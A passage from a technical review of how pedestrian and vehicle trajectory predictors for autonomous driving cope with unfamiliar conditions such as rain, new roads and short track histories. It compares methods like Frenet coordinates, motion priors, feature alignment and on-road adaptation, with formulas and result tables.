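s = Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁‖ + ‖q − p_J‖

d = ±‖x − q‖

The points pⱼ are the corners of the centreline, and p_J is the last corner before q. So s is the distance travelled along the lane, and d is the distance from its centre, here positive on the left and negative on the right.

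Suppose a centreline runs 10 metres east from (0, 0) and then turns north. A car at (9.5, 6) has passed the corner and is half a metre to the left of the line. The nearest point on the line is (10, 6), so the car's distance along the line is s = 10 + 6 = 16 and its offset is d = 0.5. A car at (16, 0.5) on a straight road heading east has the same Frenet coordinates. The predictor uses these coordinates, and a final step converts its forecasts back to map positions.

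Anyone who implements the method should check the sign of d. The published formula uses a dot product, which shows whether the car is ahead of a corner or behind it, but telling left from right takes a cross product.

To test the method, Ye and his co-authors sorted about 245,000 Argoverse 1 scenes into ten groups by the shape of the road. They trained five predictors on seven groups and tested them on the other three. The table shows the final error of the closest of six paths after three seconds, in metres:

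| Model | Familiar roads | New roads | Rise | Familiar roads, Frenet | New roads, Frenet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 1.39 | 3.75 | 170% | 1.72 | 2.02 | 18% |
| LSTM with map | 4.42 | 4.73 | 7% | 4.43 | 4.45 | 0.5% |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.25 | 12% | 1.13 | 1.15 | 2% |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.16 | 5% | 1.10 | 1.12 | 2% |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.38 | 14.5% | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.9% |

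The smaller rises in error partly reflect slightly worse results on familiar roads. On the new roads alone, the coordinates cut HiVT's error by 9% and LaneGCN's by 3%. Unmodified LaneGCN still did better there than HiVT with the new coordinates. Ye and colleagues attribute LaneGCN's robustness to its use of the relative positions of lane centrelines.

All five models date from 2022 or earlier. Current predictors such as SHARP describe each track and lane segment in local coordinates, which removes differences in position and direction but keeps the shape of a bend, so the 2023 result may still matter for them.

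Rain doesn't change the shape of a road, so these coordinates don't directly help a predictor cope with it. They may even remove useful information, because a straightened track no longer shows the bend that limits a car's speed. With the friction values used earlier, a car can take a bend with a 30-metre radius at up to 52 km/h on a dry road but only 39 km/h on a wet one. To account for this limit, the model would need the curvature from the map. The method also offers little for a pedestrian at the kerb, who has no lane to follow.

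### Starting from the present movement

For pedestrians, present speed is a better thing to hold constant. The method by Huang and colleagues described earlier does this by adding learned corrections to a constant-velocity forecast, known as a motion prior:

x(h) = x₀ + h · v + Δ(h)

The network predicts only Δ(h). If people in a new city walk faster, the term h · v includes their speed in the forecast, even if nobody in the training data walked that fast.

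In 2023, they tested this on the five scenes of ETH/UCY, training on one scene and testing on each of the others, which gives 20 pairs. The models used 3.2 seconds of history to forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The average error of the closest of 20 predicted paths fell from 0.89 to 0.49 metres. The error fell in 18 of the 20 pairs, and both exceptions were tests on the ETH scene.

The researchers then cut the average to 0.44 metres by replacing the straight-ahead starting forecast during training with whichever of five headings came closest to the actual path. If a path in the training scene curves round a building, the new starting forecast already covers most of the turn, so the network is less likely to learn that turn as a general pattern.

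The prior helped most at unusual speeds. On simulated people walking steadily at 1 metre per second, it reduced the average error from 1.12 to 0.28 metres. At 5 metres per second, a running pace, it reduced the error from 8.42 to 2.08 metres.

The learned corrections may contribute little to these gains. When the researchers trained the same network without the prior, using only simulated people who walked in straight lines, its error on the real scenes was 0.47 metres, slightly better than the 0.49 metres from real recordings with the prior. The error fell to 0.40 metres when they used the prior and also rotated, mirrored and reversed the real tracks, so the recordings did add something.

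Rain that only changes walking speed should cause this method little trouble once a person is moving. If the person is standing at the kerb, the starting forecast keeps them there, and the network has to predict the whole crossing from what it learned in other weather. Jitter in the tracks also throws the forecast off, as it does for any method that takes the velocity from the last two positions. The ETH/UCY tests understate this problem because their positions are 0.4 seconds apart. At ten samples a second, the same jitter would shift the forecast four times as far.

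### Aligning several training scenes

When a predictor is trained on recordings from more than one place, the training can favour features that are similar across those places. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume in *Recurrent Aligned Network for Generalized Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* that features common to two training datasets will also hold in a third.

Their network combines each pedestrian's position with information about the neighbours at every time step, then passes the result to a recurrent network. At each step t, it adds up its internal summaries of all the pedestrians in dataset 1 to form S₁ₜ, and does the same for dataset 2. The training loss is

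L = L_prediction + Σₜ ‖S₁ₜ − S₂ₜ‖

The second term penalises differences between the two datasets, so the network tends to drop features that reveal which dataset a track came from.

The researchers used three very different sources: ETH/UCY, drone recordings of a university campus, and the movements of NBA basketball players. They trained on two and tested on the third. They also trained each model on other ETH/UCY scenes, which separates unfamiliarity from difficulty because the test scenes stay the same. These are the average errors on ETH/UCY for the closest of 20 paths:

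| Model | Trained on other ETH/UCY scenes | Trained on campus and basketball | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Aligned Network | 0.21 m | 0.23 m | 10% |
| Graph-TERN | 0.24 m | 0.36 m | 50% |
| SocialVAE | 0.24 m | 0.49 m | 104% |

Alignment explains only a small part of this advantage. Without the alignment term, the network's error after training on campus and basketball data was 0.26 metres, so alignment reduced the error by 0.03 metres. (The paper's text swaps two versions of the network, which would make the reduction 0.04.) A version with neither alignment nor information about neighbours had an error of 0.30 metres, already well below Graph-TERN's.

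The choice of distance also matters. The error was 0.32 metres with MMD and 0.30 metres with CORAL, two standard measures of the difference between distributions. Both errors were worse than with no alignment. Dong and colleagues chose the plain distance in the formula, and they report comparing the options on the ETH/UCY test. If they based the choice on those results, the test scenes were not entirely new to the method.

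Alignment could make forecasts in rain worse. Suppose 30% of people at the kerb cross in a dry training dataset and 50% cross in a wet one. A model might use slow traffic to tell the two datasets apart, but the alignment term penalises such differences. A model that stopped using traffic speed would predict that about 40% cross in both.

### Ignoring cues that do not cause movement

Causal and invariant methods are designed to keep the cues that lead to the same future everywhere and drop those that only happen to accompany it, such as the parked cars that the model in the earlier example treats as a sign of a right turn. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes two main approaches.

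One is invariant risk minimisation. It divides the training data into environments, such as cities, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = Σₑ Rₑ(w) + λ Σₑ ‖∇Rₑ(w)‖²

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, w is the set of weights in the network's last layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇Rₑ measures how much a small change in w would alter the loss in that environment. The penalty is zero only if no small change in w would reduce the loss in any environment.

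Suppose right turns usually happen beside full car parks in one town but not in another. Giving parked cars more weight would lower the loss in the first town but raise it in the second. No single last layer is best for both towns, so the network can reduce the penalty by leaving parked cars out of the features it passes to that layer.

The other approach estimates what the model would predict from the surroundings alone. It replaces the agent's track with a stationary, average or random one, makes a second forecast and subtracts it from the original. Huang and colleagues adapted a 2021 version of this method to their 20 single-scene tests. It reduced the average error from 0.89 to 0.79 metres, a much smaller reduction than the motion prior achieved.

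A 2026 system combines a causal method with a motion prior for vehicles. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, start from the bicycle model, which describes a car by its position, heading θ and speed v:

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = v tan δ / ℓ,  dv/dt = a

Here δ is the steering angle, ℓ is the distance between the axles, and a is the acceleration. A network estimates the turning rate and the acceleration, and the equations convert them into a path. An attention mechanism then adjusts this path to the road and the traffic.

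The causal part splits the network's encoding of the map into two halves. During training, the model makes one forecast Y from the whole encoding and another, Ỹ, after random numbers have replaced the second half. The loss is

L = L(Y) + L(Ỹ) + λ · (1/T) Σₜ ‖yₜ − ỹₜ‖²

The last term penalises forecasts that depend on the second half. It is intended to move details peculiar to one city into the second half and keep useful ones in the first. However, the formula does not identify which details are peculiar to a city, so a model trained in one place could store them all in the first half.

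Zong and colleagues trained their model on Pittsburgh scenes from the nuPlan dataset and tested it on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. They also trained on a tenth of the Waymo data and tested on nuPlan. They report significantly better forecasts than rival models in both tests, but only for the ego vehicle's path. The bicycle equations assume that the wheels roll in the direction they point, so they hold on a wet road unless the vehicle skids. They also don't determine when a driver will brake.

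### A test that included rain

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied an invariance penalty across different kinds of weather. Their model uses a road user's recent track to predict one of four manoeuvres (going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping) rather than a path.

The researchers grouped the recordings by three levels of precipitation and four parts of the day. Pretraining used three versions of each track: the original, a copy with gaps in its later part, and a copy whose later part had been reversed, shifted or swapped with another track's. The network learned to represent the first two alike and the third differently. The penalty favoured features that allowed the same final layer to make this distinction in every group. The network also learned to fill in the gaps.

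The model predicted the right manoeuvre in 84.0% of cases on an ordinary test set, and in 80.6% on a combination of precipitation and time of day that it had not trained on. Because the new group was defined by both conditions, the result does not isolate the effect of rain. It also does not show that the penalty helped. Filling in the gaps brought the largest single gain in accuracy on the new group, and the researchers do not claim that the penalty made the features truly invariant.

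The task is also easier than it sounds. Gao and colleagues labelled a track "stop" if the person was already nearly still at the end of the observed history, so a simple speed check identifies every such case. Using this check and answering "straight" for everyone else gives the right answer in 83.1% of the ordinary test cases. The comparison is a little harsh, because they gave rare turns extra weight in training, which can lower overall accuracy.

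Invariant training assumes that one rule predicts movement in all weather. If people at the kerb cross more often in rain, no such rule exists, and the penalty would favour discarding the features that change with the weather.

### Coping with short histories

Rain can delay the start of a track, as the tracker example showed, so a predictor may receive half a second of history after training on two. Transformers can process the shorter track but often predict poorly from it. Xu and Fu identified two likely causes in *Adapting to Length Shift* (2024). First, some models number the time steps according to the length of the history, so the same moment gets a different number when the track is shorter. Second, the network rescales its internal values using weights it learned from full-length tracks.

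Their FlexiLength method trains on a short, a medium and a long version of each history. The three share most of the network but have separate time codes and rescaling. The long version learns from the recorded future, and the other two learn to match its forecast:

L = −log p(Y | long) + λ [KL(long ‖ medium) + KL(long ‖ short)]

KL divergence measures how far one forecast distribution is from another. On the road, the system uses the version whose track length is closest to the length available. The method assumes that a short track is the end of a longer one and has the same future.

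When the AgentFormer model had only half the usual history on nuScenes, FlexiLength training cut its final error from 4.53 to 3.91 metres. The original model's final error with the full history was 3.89 metres, so the training nearly made up for the missing half.

SHARP, from 2026, achieves lower errors. Prutsch and colleagues train it to make two forecasts for each short window of the scene, one with the information carried over from earlier windows and one without:

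L = L_with memory + L_without memory

With one second of history on Argoverse 2, the second term cut the final error from 2.55 to 1.48 metres. With the full five seconds, it raised the error only slightly, from 1.19 to 1.20 metres. Other systems depend more on a full history. When the researchers cut the history from five seconds to three, DeMo's error rose by 50% and SHARP's by 20%.

SHARP also had about half of FlexiLength's error on nuScenes, but mainly because it is a better predictor overall. When the history shrank from four positions to two, SHARP's final error rose by 4.7% and FlexiLength's by 3.4%.

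Both tests shortened clean tracks. In rain, the people a detector finds late may also be far away or in dark clothing, and their tracks may have jittery positions and missing frames. Prutsch and his co-authors expect short windows to help SHARP recover when a tracker loses someone and starts again, which would be useful in rain. Neither method addresses changes in what people decide to do.

### Wider, altered and generated data

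Training on more varied recordings can reduce the number of conditions that are new to a predictor. As described earlier, training on several driving datasets together improved transfer between them. But extra data from a different setting does not always help much. When Dong and his co-authors added the campus recordings to ETH/UCY training data, the error on other ETH/UCY scenes fell from 0.21 to 0.20 metres.

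Developers can also search existing recordings for rare scenes and give them more weight, as SafeShift did with dangerous scenes. Hagenus and colleagues note that this makes better use of the data but takes a lot of processing, because most driving is uneventful.

Altering recordings takes less work. Their survey describes rotating and mirroring tracks, adding noise, deleting road users and removing past positions to imitate late detection. Noise in the heading can imitate the effects of faulty sensors or bad weather. They warn that training on altered data often reduces accuracy on clean data. In the ETH/UCY tests, rotating, mirroring and reversing tracks without a motion prior cut the average error only from 0.89 to 0.83 metres. These changes give the model more directions of travel, but altered tracks from dry weather still don't show how road users decide in the rain.

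Generated data can supply situations that nobody recorded. The simulated walkers described above helped because they covered a wide range of speeds, which the real scenes lacked. Further training on the real scenes raised the error from 0.47 to 0.52 metres, apparently because the network lost some of what it had learned. Generated roads can also expose a predictor's weaknesses. Ye and colleagues cite a 2022 study that altered the roads in existing scenes and could make predictors fail in 60% of those scenes.

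A model trained in a simulator can learn only the behaviour in rain that the simulator's programmers put in. They can calculate braking distances on a wet road quite well, but have no comparable formula for whether a pedestrian will cross, since field studies disagree even on whether rain makes people more cautious. A model trained on simulated crossings would learn the programmers' guess and could score well on a test that contained the same guess.

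### Weather as an input

A rain signal lets the model tell the wet kerb from the dry one, but it is useless without wet examples. Suppose the first layer of the network computes

h = W·x + u·r + b

where x is the usual input and r is 1 in rain and 0 otherwise. If every training scene is dry, r is always 0, so the weights u never affect the loss and training never adjusts them. They may keep their random starting values. The first time it rains, the network adds these arbitrary numbers to its calculation, and the forecast could be worse than with no signal at all.

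A few wet scenes may be enough if rain has a large effect. In the earlier example, 20% of people cross on dry days and 50% in rain, and a model without the signal predicts 21% for both. Estimating the wet rate from n rainy cases alone gives a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. With p at 50%, three cases give an error of about 29 points, the same as the model without the signal, although both forecasts are poor. If rain raised crossing only from 20% to 25%, it would take about 80 rainy cases to match that model's error. Rain makes up 3.1% of the Shifts training data, and at that share, collecting 80 rainy cases would mean recording about 2,600 comparable cases in all weathers.

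The labels also need to be right. If 41% of the scenes labelled as rain were really dry, as in the earlier example with SWIFT's classifier, the model would learn a crossing rate of about 38% for rain, when the true rate is 50%.

Giving a predictor the measured rainfall rate could help it cope with rain heavier than any in its training data, but only if it extrapolates correctly. In the Hong Kong experiment, the fitted walking speed falls from 1.05 metres per second in light rain of 1.75 millimetres per hour to 0.99 at 5 millimetres. A straight line through those points predicts about 0.7 at 20 millimetres, but the fitted speed there is 0.91 because the effect levels off.

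The clearest evidence that weather information can help is that SWIFT improved with a weather classifier, but SWIFT had trained on every kind of weather in its test. The 2026 test by Gao and colleagues held out a combination of weather and time of day, but it used precipitation only to group the training data, not as an input to the model. A direct test would train two versions of a path predictor on the same wet and dry scenes, one with the weather signal and one without, and compare them in the rain in a new city.

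The gains below come from different datasets and prediction horizons, so their sizes can't be compared between rows. Errors are for whichever of several predicted paths is closest to the actual path, except in the last row, which uses the most likely predicted path.

| Method | Assumed to stay constant | Shift tested | Gain | Weather tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenet coordinates, 2023 (Ye and colleagues) | Movement relative to the lane | New road shapes, vehicles | HiVT's final error 1.38 to 1.26 m | No |
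| Motion prior, 2023 (Huang and colleagues) | Present speed and direction | New pedestrian scenes | Average error 0.89 to 0.49 m | No |
| Subtracting a second forecast, 2021 method (Huang and colleagues) | Bias from the surroundings is separable | New pedestrian scenes | Average error 0.89 to 0.79 m | No |
| Feature alignment, 2024 (Dong and colleagues) | Features shared by the training datasets | Campus and basketball to ETH/UCY | Average error 0.26 to 0.23 m | No |
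| Bicycle model with causal training, 2026 (Zong and colleagues) | Vehicle motion and general map features | New cities, ego vehicle | Better than rival models | No |
| Invariance penalty, 2026 (Gao and colleagues) | One rule for all weather and hours | New mix of precipitation and time of day | Not shown for the penalty itself | Yes, for manoeuvres |
| FlexiLength, 2024 (Xu and Fu) | Same future whatever the track length | Half the history, vehicles | Final error 4.53 to 3.91 m | No |
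| Training with and without memory, 2026 (Prutsch and colleagues) | Same future whatever the track length | One second of history instead of five | Final error 2.55 to 1.48 m | No |
| Weather estimate as an input (SWIFT) | Each kind of weather has similar effects everywhere | None, as all the weather was familiar | Final error 2.66 to 2.39 m | Yes, but only familiar weather |

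## Can a predictor adapt after it meets new conditions?

A predictor can adapt by learning from the new conditions. One recent system did this while running and cut its average error on unfamiliar datasets by 12 to 72%. But no test described below measured how well a predictor adapts to real rain, and updating a model on the road can make its predictions worse.

Adaptation is easier for trajectory prediction than for most machine-learning tasks because the car can record the correct answers itself, without human labeling. Three seconds after it makes a three-second forecast of a pedestrian's path, its tracker has recorded the path she took.

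The movements a car observes after making a prediction are imperfect training data. A car that drives past a pedestrian may not observe whether she crosses behind it, so complete tracks come mostly from road users who stay near the car, such as the vehicle in front. Rain can also corrupt the tracks. If the tracker has filled a gap in someone's track, the model may learn from a movement that never happened. The observed movements also depend partly on how the car itself behaved.

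### Unlabelled movement from the new place

Some methods need only short recordings of how people move in the new place, without what they did next. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Trajectory Prediction via Transferable GNN*, train on complete tracks from one scene and observed histories from another. Their graph network connects pedestrians according to the distances between them and computes a feature vector fᵢ for each person. It then summarises each scene as a weighted sum of these vectors:

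c = Σᵢ βᵢ fᵢ

The weights βᵢ come from attention, so people whose movement is typical of the scene can count for more. The training loss is

L = L_prediction + λ · (1/D) ‖c_old − c_new‖²

where D is the size of the features and λ sets the strength of the alignment. This resembles the feature alignment described earlier, except that one of the two scenes is now the place where the model will be used.

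The researchers trained on each of the five ETH/UCY scenes in turn and tested on the other four. With alignment, the closest of 20 predicted paths had an average error of 0.96 metres, compared with 1.22 metres for the best earlier predictors. Those predictors had more information, because they had also trained on complete tracks from the new scene.

The result is less impressive beside the motion prior from the previous section, which had an error of 0.49 metres on the same 20 pairs of scenes without any data from the new scene. The two tests may differ in their details, but a good assumption about walking seems to have helped more than unlabelled data. The graph network may also have been a weak predictor before it adapted. Without data from the new scene, its error was 1.19 metres even between two scenes with similar surroundings, where there should be little to adapt to.

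The alignment strength λ also matters. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the average error to 1.31 metres. Xu and colleagues compared these settings on the test scenes, which a developer with only unlabelled tracks could not do.

A teacher model can instead supply the missing futures. Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware pseudo labels for domain adaptation in pedestrian trajectory prediction*, first train a predictor on the old scene and copy it to make a teacher and a student. The teacher forecasts each person in the new scene 20 times, with a random part of its network switched off each time. One of the 20 forecasts, picked at random, becomes the student's training target, called a pseudo-label. The more the 20 forecasts disagree, the less that target counts:

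weight = 1/σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the forecasts. The student also trains on real tracks from the old scene and on copies rotated by up to 60 degrees. After each round, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, which smooths out sudden changes.

This method had a lower average error than the graph network on the same 20 pairs, though some of the improvement came from the rotated tracks. Another method that used a few complete tracks from the new scene did better on transfers between ETH and HOTEL, where people walk in very different directions.

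Neither method can correct a conditional shift. Histories from a wet street show how often people stand at the kerb, but not how often they step out, so a teacher trained on dry days will repeat roughly the dry-weather crossing rate in its pseudo-labels. The weighting also gives less weight to the cases that matter most. If the teacher's forecasts vary three times as widely for someone at the kerb as for someone walking steadily along the pavement, the person at the kerb counts for only a ninth as much.

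### A few labelled examples

Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Motion Style Transfer* that future tracks are fairly easy to collect, so methods that work without them solve a less pressing problem. The difficulty is that a new place may provide only a few tracks at first, and retraining a large network on so few can cause overfitting.

Their method, MoSA, leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a small correction to some of its layers. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

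h′ = W·h + B·A·h

The matrix A reduces h to r numbers, and B converts those into a correction with as many numbers as h. If h has 512 numbers and r is 3, W contains 262,144 weights, while A and B together contain 3,072, or about 1.2% as many. B starts at zero, so the network's forecasts are unchanged until training begins. Choosing a small r assumes that only a few things differ between settings, such as preferred speed or the distance people keep from each other.

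The researchers adapted a pedestrian predictor to cyclists on the Stanford campus, then adapted another to pedestrians at an unfamiliar junction. The table compares MoSA with retraining every weight. Errors are for the final position of the closest of 20 paths, in pixels of an overhead image:

| Labelled tracks | Cyclists, all weights | Cyclists, MoSA | New junction, all weights | New junction, MoSA |
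|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 58 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 57.3 | 50.0 | 27.9 | 25.2 |
| 20 | 52.6 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 21.7 |
| 30 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 23.2 | 20.4 |

With 30 tracks, MoSA cut the error by 28% for cyclists and 38% at the junction. But Kothari and colleagues checked the model during training on another 80 labelled tracks in the cyclist test and 40 at the junction, so the method needed more labelled data than the table shows.

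At the junction, the adapted model learned that people cross at a particular stretch of road, which nobody did in the original training scenes. Adapting to rain may be more like learning this new behaviour than like adjusting to a change in walking speed. In the earlier kerb example, 30 wet cases would cut the typical error in the crossing rate from 29 percentage points to 9.

Which part of the network to adapt depends on what has changed. Adapting the part that processes past movement worked best for a switch from cars to trucks, while a new junction required changes to the part that processes the surroundings. A person has to choose which part to adapt, and adapting the wrong one made forecasts worse. The choice would be harder for rain, which can change both speed and the use of space.

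Because the original weights stay frozen, a developer could train a correction on recordings made in wet weather and switch it on whenever the car's sensor detects rain. The car would then not have to relearn how pedestrians and vehicles move each time it rains. Kothari and colleagues did not test this.

### Learning while driving

T4P updates the predictor continuously as the car drives. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *T4P*, combine the delayed answers with an exercise in filling gaps, and give each road user a small memory of its own. In their short-horizon tests, the model receives 0.9 seconds of history and forecasts three seconds. One update cycle works as follows:

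1. The system retrieves the scene from three seconds ago. It now has each agent's history at that moment and the three seconds that followed.
2. It converts the histories, futures and lanes into tokens, and adds each agent's memory, a learned vector, to that agent's tokens.
3. It hides some lanes, the past of some agents and the future of others. The network reconstructs them from what remains.
4. The network also makes an ordinary forecast from the histories alone, and the system compares its closest path with what happened.
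5. The system adjusts the network and the memories to reduce the sum of the two errors, L = L_reconstruction + L_forecast.
6. The updated network forecasts the next three seconds from the present scene.

A new agent starts with the average memory for its type, such as pedestrian or vehicle. When a scene ends, the system averages the memories of each type and uses the results as starting points in the next scene.

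Park and colleagues trained predictors on one driving dataset and let them adapt to another. The table gives the average error of the closest of six paths, in metres, over three pairs of datasets for each horizon. All the methods started from the same kind of network, although AML replaced its last layer:

| Method | What it updates | 3-second forecasts | 6-second forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 0.956 | 0.965 |
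| DUA | Statistics that rescale the network's values | 1.050 | 1.142 |
| TENT, with delayed answers | Layers that rescale the network's values | 1.023 | 0.924 |
| AML | A replacement last layer | 0.985 | 1.311 |
| MEK | Last layer | 0.691 | 0.913 |
| T4P | Whole network and agent memories | 0.421 | 0.774 |

T4P had the lowest error in all six tests, but its advantage over no adaptation varied widely. It cut the error by 72%, from 1.391 to 0.391 metres, when a model trained on INTERACTION, a dataset of junctions, roundabouts and merges, was tested on Lyft's driving data. It cut the error on Lyft's data by only 12% when the model had been trained on Waymo's broader data, which left less to gain from adaptation.

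Reconstruction makes it safer to update the whole network. In a test where the system moved from nuScenes to Lyft data and learned from forecast errors alone, its error was 0.864 metres when it updated only the last part of the network and 0.942 metres when it updated everything. With reconstruction added, updating everything reduced the error from 0.859 to 0.776 metres. Park and colleagues think reconstruction preserves what the network has learned about how agents and lanes relate.

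T4P was also fast enough to run live on a workstation graphics card. It could keep up with new data arriving ten times a second while updating at every opportunity, and its error was 0.39 metres. MEK ran at 3.3 frames a second with an error of 0.75 metres. Updating T4P at only one in 20 opportunities raised its speed to 24 frames a second but increased its error to 0.81 metres.

The memories accounted for much of the gain. Without them, the error on the move from INTERACTION to Lyft was 0.581 metres instead of 0.391. They became less useful when the researchers cut the scenes short, because the system had less time to learn about each agent. This limit is serious for the pedestrian at the kerb, because her first complete answer arrives after 3.9 seconds of tracking and the car in the opening example reaches her in four. The system's memory of her would still be close to the average for pedestrians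 when the car had to either brake or keep going.

A shorter wait did not work as well. When MEK learned from only the first half of each actual path, its average error for three-second forecasts was 0.913 metres, compared with 0.691 metres when it waited for the whole path. Its error at the final position was the same as that of a model that had not adapted, probably because the first half of a path does not include the final position.

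### Adapting to simulated fog and snow

The 2026 test that comes closest to rain concerns the car's own plan, not its forecasts of other people. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, added artificial fog, snow and changes of brightness to recorded camera images. They let six end-to-end driving models adapt from frame to frame by reducing

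L = (1/N) Σᵢ H(qᵢ) + λ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖²

Each qᵢ is a probability from the perception part of the model, such as the probability that an object is present. H measures uncertainty and is highest when qᵢ is 50%. The second term compares p̂ₜ, the position the model planned for the car one frame earlier, with pₜ, the position the car reached.

On average across the six models, adaptation recovered 58% of the planning accuracy lost in fog and 26% of that lost in snow. Snow raised UniAD's planning error from 0.94 to 1.18 metres, and adaptation reduced it only to 1.13. The share of plans that led to a collision rose from 0.29% to 0.97% in snow, and adaptation lowered it to 0.84%.

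The updates took 20 milliseconds per frame on average and changed only about 0.01% of each model's parameters. (The paper's text puts this at 0.11%, but its own parameter counts give a tenth of that.)

Both parts of the loss can reward mistakes. A model that is 60% sure it sees a pedestrian in fog lowers the uncertainty term by becoming 90% sure, whether or not anyone is there. The second term works on recordings because a human driver chose the position pₜ. A car that follows its own plan will end up roughly where the plan sent it, so comparing the two reveals little about whether the plan was good. Fang and colleagues describe a simulated drive in which an adapted model avoided a collision, but their main results come from recordings. T4P is less exposed to this problem because it learns from the movements of other road users, who choose where they go.

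Like the artificial haze described earlier, this weather changes only the images, not how people walk or drive.

### Too little time, too few examples

A shower may end before the model has learned much about how people behave in it. The model can learn traffic speed quickly because every nearby vehicle provides an example within seconds, but crossing behaviour takes longer. In the German recordings described earlier, 74 hours of driving yielded roughly 3,900 crossings by people who were not actors, or about 53 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute shower would supply about 18 crossings, and few would begin with someone standing at the kerb in front of the car. The model might also apply what it learned in the rain to dry streets afterwards.

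Near-collisions are much rarer, so a single car can't learn about them from its own experience. One remedy is to make better use of the failures that do occur. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes predictors that look up similar past cases in a memory, and a proposal to store the cases with the largest errors. In rain, however, some of the largest errors may come from broken tracks, and the memory would store those too.

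### Forgetting and self-reinforcing errors

When a network trains on new data alone, it can lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Schischka, Gosala and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting*, taught a camera-based model new types of road user one at a time, starting with cars and then pedestrians. At each step, the training data had labels only for the new type. The table shows how well the final model detected and forecast cars, on a score that penalises false alarms:

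| Source of labels for cars in later steps | Score for cars |
|---|---|
| Human labels for every type, all learned together | 45.9% |
| None | 0% |
| The old model's forecasts | 3.3% |
| The old model's detections in later frames | 19.8% |

When trained without car labels, the model forgot cars completely. This is an extreme case, because the training treated every unlabelled car as background. Using the old model's forecasts as labels barely helped. The old model's detections from later moments made better labels because they recorded where a car had gone, as the delayed answers in T4P do.

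Even so, errors built up as the model became more confident at each step and detected more objects that did not exist, which then became labels for the next step. Schischka and colleagues reduced this buildup by checking each label against a separate vision-language model. In heavy rain, both models may miss the same people, which would weaken the check.

The usual way to reduce forgetting is to keep some old examples and train on them alongside the new ones. In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) store two sets: one chosen to be as varied as possible and one drawn at random. The model learns traffic scenarios from the INTERACTION dataset one after another, without any signal marking when one ends and the next begins. Not needing that signal makes the method suited to weather, which often changes gradually. The method reduced forgetting by 23% on average, so most of the forgetting remained.

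The varied set matters for rare conditions. If 3.1% of a car's driving is in rain, as in the Shifts data, 1,000 stored examples chosen at random would include about 31 from rain, and very few of those would involve a pedestrian at a kerb.

### Approving a model that changes

A safety test normally applies to one fixed version of a model. A predictor that updates ten times a second goes through up to 36,000 versions in an hour, and every car in a fleet would have different ones, so nobody can test them all before use.

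The cautious alternative is to collect data on the road, update the model offline and test it before release. *ContinualDrive*, by Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), shows why even planned updates need that test. They updated each of two trained planners with seven groups of recordings in turn, then compared the results with the original version in simulated driving. In 24 main runs, no update method measurably improved on the original.

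The table shows one series of updates to Diffusion Planner, which originally scored 0.823 and passed 48 of 56 scenarios:

| Update method | Final driving score | Passed before, now fails | Failed before, now passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Small added layers only | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Small added layers, with stored old examples | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |

Freezing the original network, as MoSA does, was not enough to protect earlier skills. The order of the updates also affected the score. When the seven groups came in reverse order, the version with small added layers scored 0.776 instead of 0.318.

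Error against recorded paths was a poor basis for approving updates. In all 12 runs with the other planner, PlanTF, the updated version drove worse than the original, even though it matched recorded paths more closely in half of them. Li and colleagues therefore count the scenarios that a planner passed before the update but fails after it, because an average can hide these failures. They do not sort their scenarios by weather, so a planner could pass this test and still drive worse in rain than it did before.

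If a model must learn on the road, developers can limit how far it changes. Fang and colleagues undo any update that does not improve the match between the earlier plan and the car's actual position. They also keep each adapted parameter within 0.005 of its recent average. On noisy images, UniAD's collision rate was 0.95% without adaptation, 0.96% with adaptation that never undid updates, and 0.72% with the full system.

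That second limit does not prevent slow drift, because the average moves too. With their settings, it can shift by up to 0.001 per update, so 1,000 updates in the same direction could change a parameter by 1. That would be a large change for some of the parameters, which are scaling factors that normally start at 1. In the experiments, the model returned to its original state after each short scene, which kept the drift small. A regulator could require such resets and a fixed limit on the distance from the approved version, but even a small change in parameters can alter a decision at the kerb.

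Separate corrections for dry and wet weather would be easier to approve, because each corrected model stays fixed and developers can test it in advance. They would need enough recordings from wet weather to train and test the wet version, and the car would need a reliable way to detect when to use it.

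## Can a vehicle tell that its forecasts have become unreliable, and what can it do then?

A vehicle can detect some unfamiliar conditions, but current detectors miss many and raise many false alarms. On the Shifts data, a 2026 method gave a shifted scene a higher alarm score than a familiar one in 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the shifted scenes were dry streets in new cities, so the figure doesn't measure how well the method detects rain. After an alarm, the vehicle can plan more cautiously, switch to a simpler predictor, slow down or stop. Waymo suspended its robotaxi service several times in 2025 and 2026 because of storms, but the reported problem was flooding, not bad forecasts of people's movements.

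### Two kinds of uncertainty

A pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait, and even an excellent model can't predict which with certainty. Researchers call this data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more recordings of the same kind do not reduce it. Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of relevant training data. For example, a model trained only in Moscow has some knowledge uncertainty in Tel Aviv, which recordings from Tel Aviv would reduce.

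A single forecast does not show why the outcome is uncertain. If a model gives a 50% probability that a pedestrian will cross, half the people in thousands of similar recordings may have crossed, or the model may have had no similar recordings to learn from.

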